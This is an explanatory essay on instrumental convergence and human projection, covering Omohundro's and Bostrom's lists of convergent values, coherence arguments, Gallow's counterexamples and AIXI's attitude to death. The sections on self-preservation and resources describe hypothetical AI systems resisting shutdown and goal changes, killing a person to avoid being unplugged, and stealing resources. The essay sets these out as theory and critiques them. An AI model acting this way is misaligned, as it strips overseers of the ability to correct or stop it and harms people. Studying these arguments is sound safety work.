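# Which instrumental values hold across all possible agents, and how to test for human projection

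## What does it mean to say that a value is useful to every agent?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims have reason to want many of the same things as means to those aims. A doctor looking for a cure, a shoe company and a chess program have little in common, but each does better if it keeps going, learns about its surroundings and has more resources. The idea matters most to people who must predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants, which is why much of the writing about it concerns future artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in two papers in 2008. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave it the definition that most later authors quote. Philosophers and machine learning researchers have since tried to prove, narrow or refute the idea. They disagree partly because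 "useful to every agent" can mean several different claims, some much stronger than others.

### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent is anything that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. It doesn't need feelings or a body. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly describes artificial agents as systems that have goals in the external world, hold beliefs about that world, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.

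A final goal, also called a terminal value, is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is worth having because it helps to reach a final goal. One way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, which is good because it pleases them, and eventually the only answer left is "it just is". The entry is about what is morally good, but the question here is only what the agent in fact wants, so the chain may end in something that nobody would call good. An agent can also value the same thing in both ways. People usually want to survive for its own sake as well as for what they can do while alive.

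To compare options when results are uncertain, decision theorists give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose two machines are at identical remote stations, each with one generator and a month to run. One machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, and the other's is to calculate digits of pi. Each can start work immediately with the power it has, or spend the first few days building a second generator. Building it succeeds four times in five, and a failed attempt wastes the time and fuel spent on it. For simplicity, let utility equal the number of paperclips made or digits calculated.

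| Option | What happens | Probability | Utility to the paperclip agent | Utility to the pi agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | One generator runs all month | 1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Build first | The second generator works | 0.8 | 200 | 9,000 |
| Build first | The second generator fails | 0.2 | 50 | 2,000 |

For the paperclip agent, building a second generator first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, against 100 for starting at once. For the pi agent, the figures are 0.8 × 9,000 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 7,600 against 5,000. Neither agent values generators for their own sake or cares what the other is making, but on these numbers a second generator has instrumental value for both, so both build one.

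The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its choices, and that no common scale connects one agent's numbers with another's. So the fact that 7,600 is larger than 170 doesn't show that the pi agent wants the generator more. A claim of convergence therefore compares each agent's options only with that agent's other options.

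To predict what an agent will do, we need to know the sizes of the gaps between its utilities as well as the order in which it ranks outcomes. Suppose the paperclip agent needs about a hundred clips and has little use for more, so that 50 clips are worth 0 to it, 100 clips 90, and 200 clips 100. It still prefers more clips to fewer. But building first is now worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, while starting at once is worth 90, so the agent doesn't build the second generator.

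Expected utility theory puts no limit on what an agent may want, whether that is only its own welfare or only the welfare of strangers. But it does assume a way of choosing means, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption, though it is standard in the field. Some authors doubt that it fits the agents we know. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. They have many values, often inconsistent with one another, and different circumstances activate different ones. If that is right, a theorem about all expected-utility maximisers covers every possible final goal but leaves out many things that most people would call agents, including humans.

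### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and a search for good plans can serve one goal as well as another. He therefore sees no basis for assuming that a brilliant mind would not devote itself to making paperclips.

Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish skill at planning from rationality in a richer sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because his thesis depends only on the possibility that such a man could plan around the preference with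 perfect skill.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals are likely or easy to build into a machine. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak reading, that almost every pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong reading.

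The thesis also depends on what counts as intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could be a form of intelligence. Anyone who uses the word that way can deny that a paperclip maximiser is very intelligent. But the machine's plans would be just as good, and that is what matters for predicting its behaviour.

If a highly intelligent agent could have any final goal, an observer can infer almost nothing about its goals from its intelligence. Bostrom lists three other ways to predict what an agent will pursue. The observer may know what the designers meant the agent to want and trust that they succeeded. The agent may be a copy of a human mind and have inherited human motives. Or the observer can look for means that would serve a wide range of goals, which is the only option when the observer knows virtually nothing about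 the agent's goals.

The Arbital article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this kind of reasoning with a traveller on a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables carrying high-voltage current. She cannot tell whether the builders were making cars or computers. But she can conclude that somebody built the structure for a purpose by considering what efficient manufacturing of almost any kind would require.

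### Bostrom's definition of convergence

Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances that an agent's goal is realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. His candidates include self-preservation and acquiring resources. Later authors often group the candidates together as power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and each formal paper gives power its own precise definition.

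Omohundro used the term "basic AI drives" for tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but hardly anyone has a drive to do it. Convergence in this sense depends on what agents have reason to do, so an agent may have excellent reason to build a second generator even if it feels no attachment to one.

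The definition doesn't specify how wide either of its ranges is. Just before it, Bostrom writes of objectives that help with "almost any final goal", which is a much stronger claim than a wide range of goals. Goals that require large engineering projects form a wide range, but they might still be a small fraction of all possible goals. Other writers differ in the same way. Of the formulations that Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, some have "a wide range" or "a wide variety" of final goals and one has "almost any".

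### Three strengths of the claim

Taken strictly, "useful to every agent" means useful to every possible agent. A single exception refutes the claim, even if it is a bizarre agent that nobody would ever build. For example, if one possible agent's only final goal is that no station ever has two generators, then a second generator is not a universal instrumental value, no matter how many other agents would find it useful.

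A weaker claim is that the value is useful to most agents. This sounds like a matter of counting, but there are infinitely many possible utility functions, and "most" has no meaning until somebody decides how much weight each should carry. The usual device is to give the agent random goals: a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that is meant to express ignorance of what the agent wants. Tarsney sets three conditions on the distribution:

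- It favours no outcome over another, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.
- It excludes no region of possible utility functions in advance.
- It gives probability zero to complete indifference, since a system that values every outcome equally has in effect no goals.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from the same idea of ignorance but uses somewhat different conditions. Gallow assumes that every outcome satisfies the agent equally well on average, and that an outcome is as likely to exceed that average by a given margin as to fall short of it by the same margin. He also assumes that learning how much the agent likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. Tarsney does not make that last assumption. Two authors can therefore both write about "most agents" while weighting the possibilities differently.

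Tarsney and Gallow also use different thresholds for convergence. For a choice between two options, Tarsney defines three grades. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the favoured option as the other, is strictly more likely to choose it, or chooses it with probability 1. Even the strongest grade doesn't cover every possible agent, because a distribution can give probability zero to possible agents that choose differently. Gallow considers choices among any number of acts, and asks whether a random agent has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing a particular act from *n* acts. With three acts, one that random agents choose 40 per cent of the time would meet this threshold, although they choose one of the other two more often than not.

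The most modest version covers most agents in a given kind of situation. In the example of the two stations, the choice to build first depended on the odds. If the chance of success falls from 80 to 20 per cent, building first is worth only 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 50 = 80 to the paperclip agent and 0.2 × 9,000 + 0.8 × 2,000 = 3,400 to the pi agent. Both then start at once, though their goals have not changed. Bostrom also limits some of his claims to particular circumstances. He argues that a superintelligence with no rivals and cheap space travel would have reason to gather resources without limit for an extremely wide range of final goals, whereas an agent without such technology, or one that arrives after competitors have taken everything within reach, may have no reason to try.

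Gallow says that he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires, but none to spread them over all the decisions it could face. This makes it hard to remove the restriction by averaging over decisions as well as desires. A theorem that appears to be about most agents may therefore be about most agents in one type of decision, and that type needs as much scrutiny as the weighting of desires.

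At the lower odds, a second generator would still be useful to both agents if they had it, but neither would try to build one. "Would be useful to have" and "would be pursued" are therefore separate claims at each of these strengths.

### Human projection

Human projection means attributing a value to agents in general because people hold it or find it attractive. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recalled old science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He found her attractive himself and treated this as a fact about her that any creature would notice.

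The same mistake is easy to make with an abstract noun, and harder to notice. People who list universal values have strong preferences themselves, and the minds they know best are human. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us only because we judge by the range of human personalities, and that they are very similar when compared with all possible minds. Someone who tests a proposed value against a varied set of people may therefore have sampled a small part of the space of possible minds and mistaken it for the whole. Gallow similarly warns against judging convergence from the few desires that happen to come to mind, which he calls "projecting human-like desires on an alien intelligence".

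Human preferences can also decide which values get onto the list. In 2008, Yudkowsky accused a proponent of universal instrumental values of including "creativity" only because it appeals to people. But a value that people prize may still be useful to other agents. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, and a paperclip maximiser without that desire could still have reason to keep itself running, because it could then make more paperclips. To find out whether a value is projected, one has to check whether the argument for it still works for an agent that does not share the human liking.

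## Why would agents with different goals want the same things?

The arguments for convergent instrumental values follow a pattern. If something would help an agent get what it wants, and the agent would gain more from it than it gives up to get it, then an agent that recognizes this has a reason to get it. These premises hold more often for some values than for others, and both Omohundro and Bostrom acknowledge exceptions.

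Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of that paper, illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. In his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

### Self-preservation

If somebody unplugs the chess robot, it wins no more games. That outcome is very bad by the robot's own utility function, so the robot has reason to prevent it, even though it doesn't fear death. Omohundro expects such a system to strengthen its body, store its data in several places, guard against intruders and learn to detect deception.

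Bostrom states the premises more carefully. The agent's final goal must extend some way into the future, and the agent, if it still exists, must sometimes be able to help achieve it. He concludes that under a fairly wide range of conditions, an agent with no intrinsic interest in survival would still care about it to some degree. The argument does not show that an agent whose task ends tonight would care about surviving past then. It is also weaker if the agent has copies, since the others can carry on when one stops. Omohundro thinks each copy would usually still protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

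The agent must also be able to consider its own destruction. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the possibilities its designers gave it to search. An ordinary chess program searches board positions, which don't include being unplugged, and more computing power would only help it search more of them. This is a good objection to any claim about all goal-seeking programs, but it doesn't apply to the robot Omohundro has in mind. He defines an intelligent system as one that chooses actions in the world according to how likely they are to achieve its goal. His argument therefore covers agents that represent the outside world and their own place in it, and even great skill at chess is not evidence that a system does this.

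Omohundro also predicts that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it will try to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. This follows only if the robot has a good chance of winning the fight and expects to do better by fighting than by bargaining. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly argues that an AI system that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, is less likely to succeed and has less motive to choose conflict over cooperation.

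### Keeping the same goals

An agent judges its plans by the goals it has now. If somebody offered to change the chess robot so that it also valued playing checkers, the changed robot might be satisfied with a mixture of the two games. But the present robot values only chess, and it foresees playing fewer games of it after the change, so Omohundro expects it to resist.

Bostrom uses the same reasoning but restricts it to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals when it learns something new. He considers preserving goals to be, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. A program that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly may lose little when one copy stops, as long as something continues to pursue the same goals.

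Omohundro admits three exceptions, which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically somewhere:

- The utility function may refer to itself. If an agent wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, the best thing it can do is to change that function.
- Storage may be expensive. An agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.
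- A change may deter enemies. An agent that comes to value revenge for its own sake, and can show others that it does, makes its threats credible. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

He thinks the first two will seldom matter. His 2013 article adds bargains made under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Bostrom's exceptions also include commitments and the resources that storage uses, though his example of a commitment is keeping promises, which could win the agent deals it would otherwise miss. He adds that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. People who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now.

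Several of these exceptions are ordinary. Any agent that depends on the trust or goodwill of others may benefit from changing its goals. The case for goal preservation is therefore strongest for an agent that can get what it wants without their help.

### Self-improvement, knowledge and technology

A system uses resources only once to improve its algorithms but benefits for the rest of its existence, so Omohundro expects systems to make such improvements early. But a faulty change could alter the system's goals for just as long, so he infers that a system will study its own workings and make its goals explicit before it changes anything. He doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by making a system averse to editing its own code, because it might build another program to do the forbidden work.

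Bostrom calls this category cognitive enhancement and includes many kinds of information in it. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the difference between what an agent can expect if it decides with the information and what it can expect without it. In the earlier example of two machines at remote stations, attempts to build a second generator succeed four times in five. If a test could reveal in advance whether an attempt would succeed, each agent would build after a good result and start work at once after a bad one. The paperclip agent would expect 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180 clips, up from 170. The pi agent would expect 0.8 × 9,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 8,200 digits, up from 7,600. Both have reason to run the test if it uses few resources. But if a failed attempt didn't reduce their output, both could try to build without testing, and the test would be worthless.

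Bostrom's exceptions follow from this. Knowledge that will never affect a decision has no instrumental value, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Thinking also uses resources. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Humans don't fit well with the more confident versions of the claim. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 5* that people often make no effort to become more rational, and some refuse on principle. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. The article also mentions people who sacrifice cognitive ability for pleasure. A commenter replied that these people are giving up a means to get an end, which is what one should expect if cognitive ability is an instrumental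 value. The reply is fair, but it also means that knowing reasoning is useful to an agent isn't enough to predict how much of it the agent will seek.

Bostrom uses "better technology" to mean more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. An agent has reason to pursue a technology only if the gain outweighs the resources needed to develop it, learn to use it and fit it in with what the agent already has. Whether a technology is worth having also depends on whose goals are at stake. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected their skills to lose value may have had good reason to oppose them. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might avoid a technology that could threaten its internal stability.

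### Resources and their efficient use

Omohundro claims that an agent with almost any goal can do better with more physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). The chess robot would benefit from more computers, and from money for chess books and tutors. Acquiring resources early gives an agent longer to use them and keeps them out of its competitors' reach. The robot's goal gives it no reason to avoid theft, so Omohundro predicts that it would break into computers and rob banks.

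Bostrom argues that even agents with modest goals could have reason to acquire resources without limit. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers that better plan how to use the planet. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check would add a little less certainty than the last, but the agent would keep checking as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

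Agents with different goals would all want extra resources only if getting them didn't sacrifice anything the agents care about. In the earlier example, the agent that needed about a hundred clips turned down a second generator because trying to build one put the clips at risk. Bostrom's argument assumes that space travel takes few resources. That would keep such sacrifices very small, since the descendants of a single self-reproducing spacecraft could gather material across the universe.

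The argument for using resources efficiently assumes less about the agent's surroundings. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is that an agent should divide each resource so that a little more of it would add the same expected utility in every use. If another $100 spent on computing would win the robot three more games, and another $100 on tutoring would win it one, it should move money from tutoring to computing until the two gains are equal. The reasoning applies to any agent with a limited supply of something useful, although searching for savings takes time and may not be worth it for a short or easy task.

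### How the two lists differ

Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His 2013 article replaces creativity with self-improvement. Bostrom lists five categories: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He leaves out creativity and has no separate category for efficiency, though he discusses faster algorithms and cheaper materials under technology. Omohundro's 2013 article treats protecting goals as part of self-protection, but Bostrom separates the two because goals can outlast a particular body.

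Bostrom also makes weaker claims than Omohundro, who often writes that "almost all" or "virtually every" system will have a drive. Bostrom attaches conditions to each value and discusses at length when they fail. He warns that even a correct list of these values would not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligence might pursue resources by a method that no human has thought of.

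Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that AI systems with no special design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because each step that takes a system from playing chess to acquiring resources makes it better at chess. The strong claim needs further assumptions, one of which Omohundro defends with an argument from economics.

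### Why Omohundro expects consistent preferences

Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will come to resemble expected-utility maximisers, even if nobody designs them that way, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. In his example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in New York and pays $100 for each trip to a city it prefers, it will go to Memphis, then Chicago, then back to New York, spending $300 to end up where it began. A trader selling the tickets could repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent ran out of money.

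Omohundro thinks markets and natural selection tend to remove such weaknesses because rivals have an incentive to find them. But these pressures affect only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness, and it would have reason to remove each one if the repair took few enough resources. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also suggests that competition may select for agents that behave like maximisers, but it criticises the classical theory for assuming unlimited computing power.

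The mathematical background is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
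- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. This doesn't imply that an agent that violates one of them will lose anything.

### Objections to the coherence argument

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to fill that gap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replies that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. The case for maximising expected utility has to rest on separate money-pump arguments for the axioms.

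Completeness is a weak point. Suppose an agent owns a rare map and a pound, and cannot rank the two together against a rare manuscript. It isn't indifferent, because adding a pound to either side would not give it a preference. It might swap the map and the pound for the manuscript, and later the manuscript for the map alone, leaving it a pound poorer. But it can avoid this by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already given up. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen proposed a formal rule in 2023 that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. In the most extensive defence of the axioms, Gustafsson uses completeness to argue for the other three, so the dispute affects them too.

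Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he finds no money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of a particular outcome. The agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choice may look foolish.

Bales also doubts that advanced systems would remove all their inconsistencies. An inconsistency does no harm until another agent exploits it or circumstances turn it into a loss, and most real exploitation relies on force, fraud or better information, which consistent preferences don't prevent. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a three-member board, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer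 Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Bostrom likewise observes that an agent has little to lose from some incoherent beliefs if it refuses to bet or never meets a clever bookmaker.

Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world can take an impractical amount of computation. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that a maximiser will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might therefore decide that becoming a maximiser is too dangerous. In that case, wanting to preserve its goals would give it a reason to leave its preferences inconsistent.

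Even if a system did become a maximiser, that alone would not help anyone predict what it will do. Bales describes an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent appears to be the victim of a money pump, but it could be maximising a utility function that favours bananas at the first trade, carrots at the second and apples at the third. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* attributes the general argument to the AI researcher Rohin Shah: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a machine that sits still while somebody unplugs it maximises a function that gives 1 to sitting still and 0 to everything else.

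The best reply is that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even though coherence does not guarantee goals. Grace (2021) argues this against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) limits the claim to systems that already have some minimal degree of goal-directedness. Such a system values something, and the risk of losing it gives the system some reason to become more coherent. Bales similarly accepts that advanced systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. But he thinks that predicting they will seek survival or resources also requires an assumption about their goals, such as that a system gains one unit of utility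 for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many.

This reply is convincing, but it leaves open where such goals would come from. Most of Omohundro's and Bostrom's other arguments don't require perfect consistency. A chess robot that wants to win two tournaments but cannot rank them still has a reason to avoid being unplugged, because it could then win neither. Those arguments do require an agent that cares about future events in the world and can plan for them, and the coherence argument does not show that advanced systems will be such agents.

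### What each candidate depends on

| Candidate | Assumption about the agent | Assumption about its world |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its goal extends into the future, and it can consider its own destruction | No copy or successor would serve the goal equally well |
| Keeping the same goals | It plans over a long horizon and has no final goal of changing its goals | It can act alone, or gains little from deals that require a change |
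| Self-improvement and knowledge | It has time to benefit and does not value ignorance for its own sake | Better reasoning or information would change its decisions, and advice is not a cheap substitute |
| Better technology | Its goal involves making or changing things | The gains exceed the costs of development and use, including any harm to the agent's position |
| Acquiring resources without limit | Its goal is unbounded, or more resources can always make success a little more certain | Resources serve almost any purpose and cost very little, and no rival blocks access to them |
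| Efficient use of resources | It has a continuing use for whatever it saves | Useful resources are scarce, and finding savings costs less than they bring |
| Consistent preferences | It already has goals and can afford to find and repair inconsistencies | Other agents or ordinary events would make the inconsistencies costly |

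## Is there anything that every possible agent would pursue?

It is easy to construct an exception to almost any claim about what every possible agent would pursue.

### A button that every mind would press

In 2008 Yudkowsky objected to the word "universal" in the phrase "universal instrumental values". Whatever a green button does, even if it doubles the agent's intelligence or hands it a fleet of spaceships, some possible mind has a utility function that ranks leaving the button alone above everything else. So there is no button that all possible minds would press.

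*No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a general reason to expect exceptions like this. A statement about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. That number proves little by itself, since some statements about all minds are true by definition. The paper's method for building exceptions is more convincing. If a mind contains a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument, an engineer could build a nearly identical mind with an extra mechanism that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. The engineer could reverse a signal to press a button in the same way.

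Gallow proved two results that yield exceptions among agents that maximise expected utility perfectly. Excluding the altered machine as a broken agent therefore wouldn't remove every exception.

### Gallow's propositions

Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to each "world" (each way things might turn out). He states in Proposition 1 that if two acts A and B have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires make A the better choice and infinitely many others make B better.

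The proof is short. If the acts differ in their expected consequences, there is some set of worlds X that A makes more likely than B does. Take an agent that gives utility x to every world in X and a lower utility y to every other world. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = (x − y) × [P(X given A) − P(X given B)].

Both factors are positive, so the agent prefers A. A set of worlds that B makes more likely gives the opposite preference.

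For example, each of the earlier machines at remote stations could start work at once or first try to build a second generator, with an 80 per cent chance of success. Let X be the worlds in which the station never has two generators, and set x to 1 and y to 0. A machine with these utilities starts at once, because that has an expected utility of 1, while building first has an expected utility of 0.2. A higher chance of success would strengthen its preference for starting at once.

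The result is weaker than the phrase "infinitely many" suggests, because the functions in the proof differ only in the values of x and y and so are all rescaled versions of one pattern of preference. Small changes to the utilities of individual worlds would produce agents that have different preferences and still make the same choice, but the proposition doesn't establish how common such agents are.

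Proposition 1 compares two acts at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that every act is some agent's favourite. Suppose an agent can take any one of three prizes, or let a machine pick one at random. If the prizes are worth 10, 4 and 1 to the agent, the random draw is worth 5, less than the best prize. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so an agent that cares only about the prizes never prefers the draw to its favourite prize.

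Gallow calls this a "small world" decision, adapting a term from the statistician Leonard Savage. Its outcome descriptions leave out which act the agent chose, so different acts can lead to the same outcome. In a "grand world" decision, the description of each outcome includes the act. Choosing a watch and getting the same watch from a random draw are then two different outcomes, and an agent that enjoys surprises can prefer the draw.

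In a grand world decision, infinitely many desires make any given act better than every alternative (Proposition 2). The proof is a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's button argument. If an agent assigns utility x to all the worlds in which it performs that act and a lower utility y to all the others, the act has expected utility x and every alternative has expected utility y.

Gallow thinks that real decisions are grand world decisions. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations, even to do something that would help it later. This view is reasonable, but it allows for agents that value a particular movement for its own sake, and some readers will doubt that such agents matter. The case against universal instrumental values doesn't depend on them, because Proposition 1 also holds in small worlds, and the agent that objects to second generators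 cares only about what is at the station.

One could still make power useful to every agent by defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice. Gallow replies that birthday candles are useful in the same sense, provided that they require no sacrifice from the agent. The definition also picks out different things for different agents, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

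### Exceptions to the usual candidates

Gallow gives three examples of agents that would reject items on Bostrom's list. The simplest wants only to kill itself and can do so immediately, so it has no reason to preserve itself. But if it first had to travel to find the means, it would have reason to survive the journey.

Another agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its mind, developing technology or gathering resources would delay the delivery. Unlike a wish to die, this goal is quite ordinary and resembles many errands. The agent still has to survive until it hands over the milk, so it is an exception to most of Bostrom's list but not to self-preservation.

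Gallow's strangest agent faces two buttons and wants only to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing the left button changes its goal to pushing the right one as many times as possible, and pushing the right button changes its goal back. If the agent starts by pushing left, it will alternate between the buttons and push left every other turn. Refusing to push left would protect its original goal but result in no left pushes, so changing that goal is the best way to achieve it. The example is contrived, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue more broadly in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require any agent to preserve its goals.

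### Death and the sign of the rewards

An agent can seek death without explicitly wishing to die. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines this in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer could carry out the calculation.

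At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward. The probabilities it assigns to all possible observations and rewards may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent no longer observes or acts. They prove that such an agent treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

The consequences are clearest for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0. If rewards can't be negative, that action must be worth more than 0, so the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

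Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.9 per step from one way of living, 0.2 from another, and 0 once it is dead. It prefers the first life, then the second, then death. Subtracting 1 from the two living rewards makes them −0.1 and −0.8 but leaves death at 0. The agent still prefers the first life to the second, but it now prefers death to both. So a designer who chooses between a reward range of 0 to 1 and one of −1 to 0 is also choosing between an agent that avoids death and one that seeks it, even if the designer thinks the ranges are interchangeable.

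AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can never observe its own death, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that its surroundings are safe. Martin and colleagues prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk on the path it is taking shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that an action it never takes, such as walking off a cliff, would kill it, because it never gets evidence that the action is safe. An agent with good reason to avoid death may therefore take too few precautions against the risks it runs every day.

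Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently. Still, these results show that skill at planning doesn't make an agent want to live.

### Choosing a weighting over agents

Since nothing holds for every possible agent, a useful claim has to be about most agents, and its truth depends on how much weight each agent gets. The online essay *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that most possible minds would do the minimum their selectors required and then, say, shut down or dream of butter. A commenter objected that one can construct a distribution over minds that makes almost any such claim true. The essay's author replied with one that favours short programs and discards those that fail a simple test, such as classifying pictures of cats.

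That answer weights programs, many of which have no goals in the ordinary sense, whereas most formal work on convergence weights utility functions. The choice matters because the essay accepts that convergence is a natural result for agents that maximise simple utility functions. It differs from the usual view mainly on how many possible minds are like that.

One approach to utility functions is to treat all outcomes equally, as Tarsney and Gallow do. This expresses ignorance well, but if the utilities are independent, as Gallow assumes, a typical agent has arbitrary likes and dislikes. It might love one arrangement of furniture and hate another that differs by an inch. Few goals that people can state are this arbitrary.

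The alternative is to favour simple goals. A common method halves a goal's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, so a goal that takes 20 bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. "Make as many paperclips as possible" would get far more weight than a list of a million unrelated utilities.

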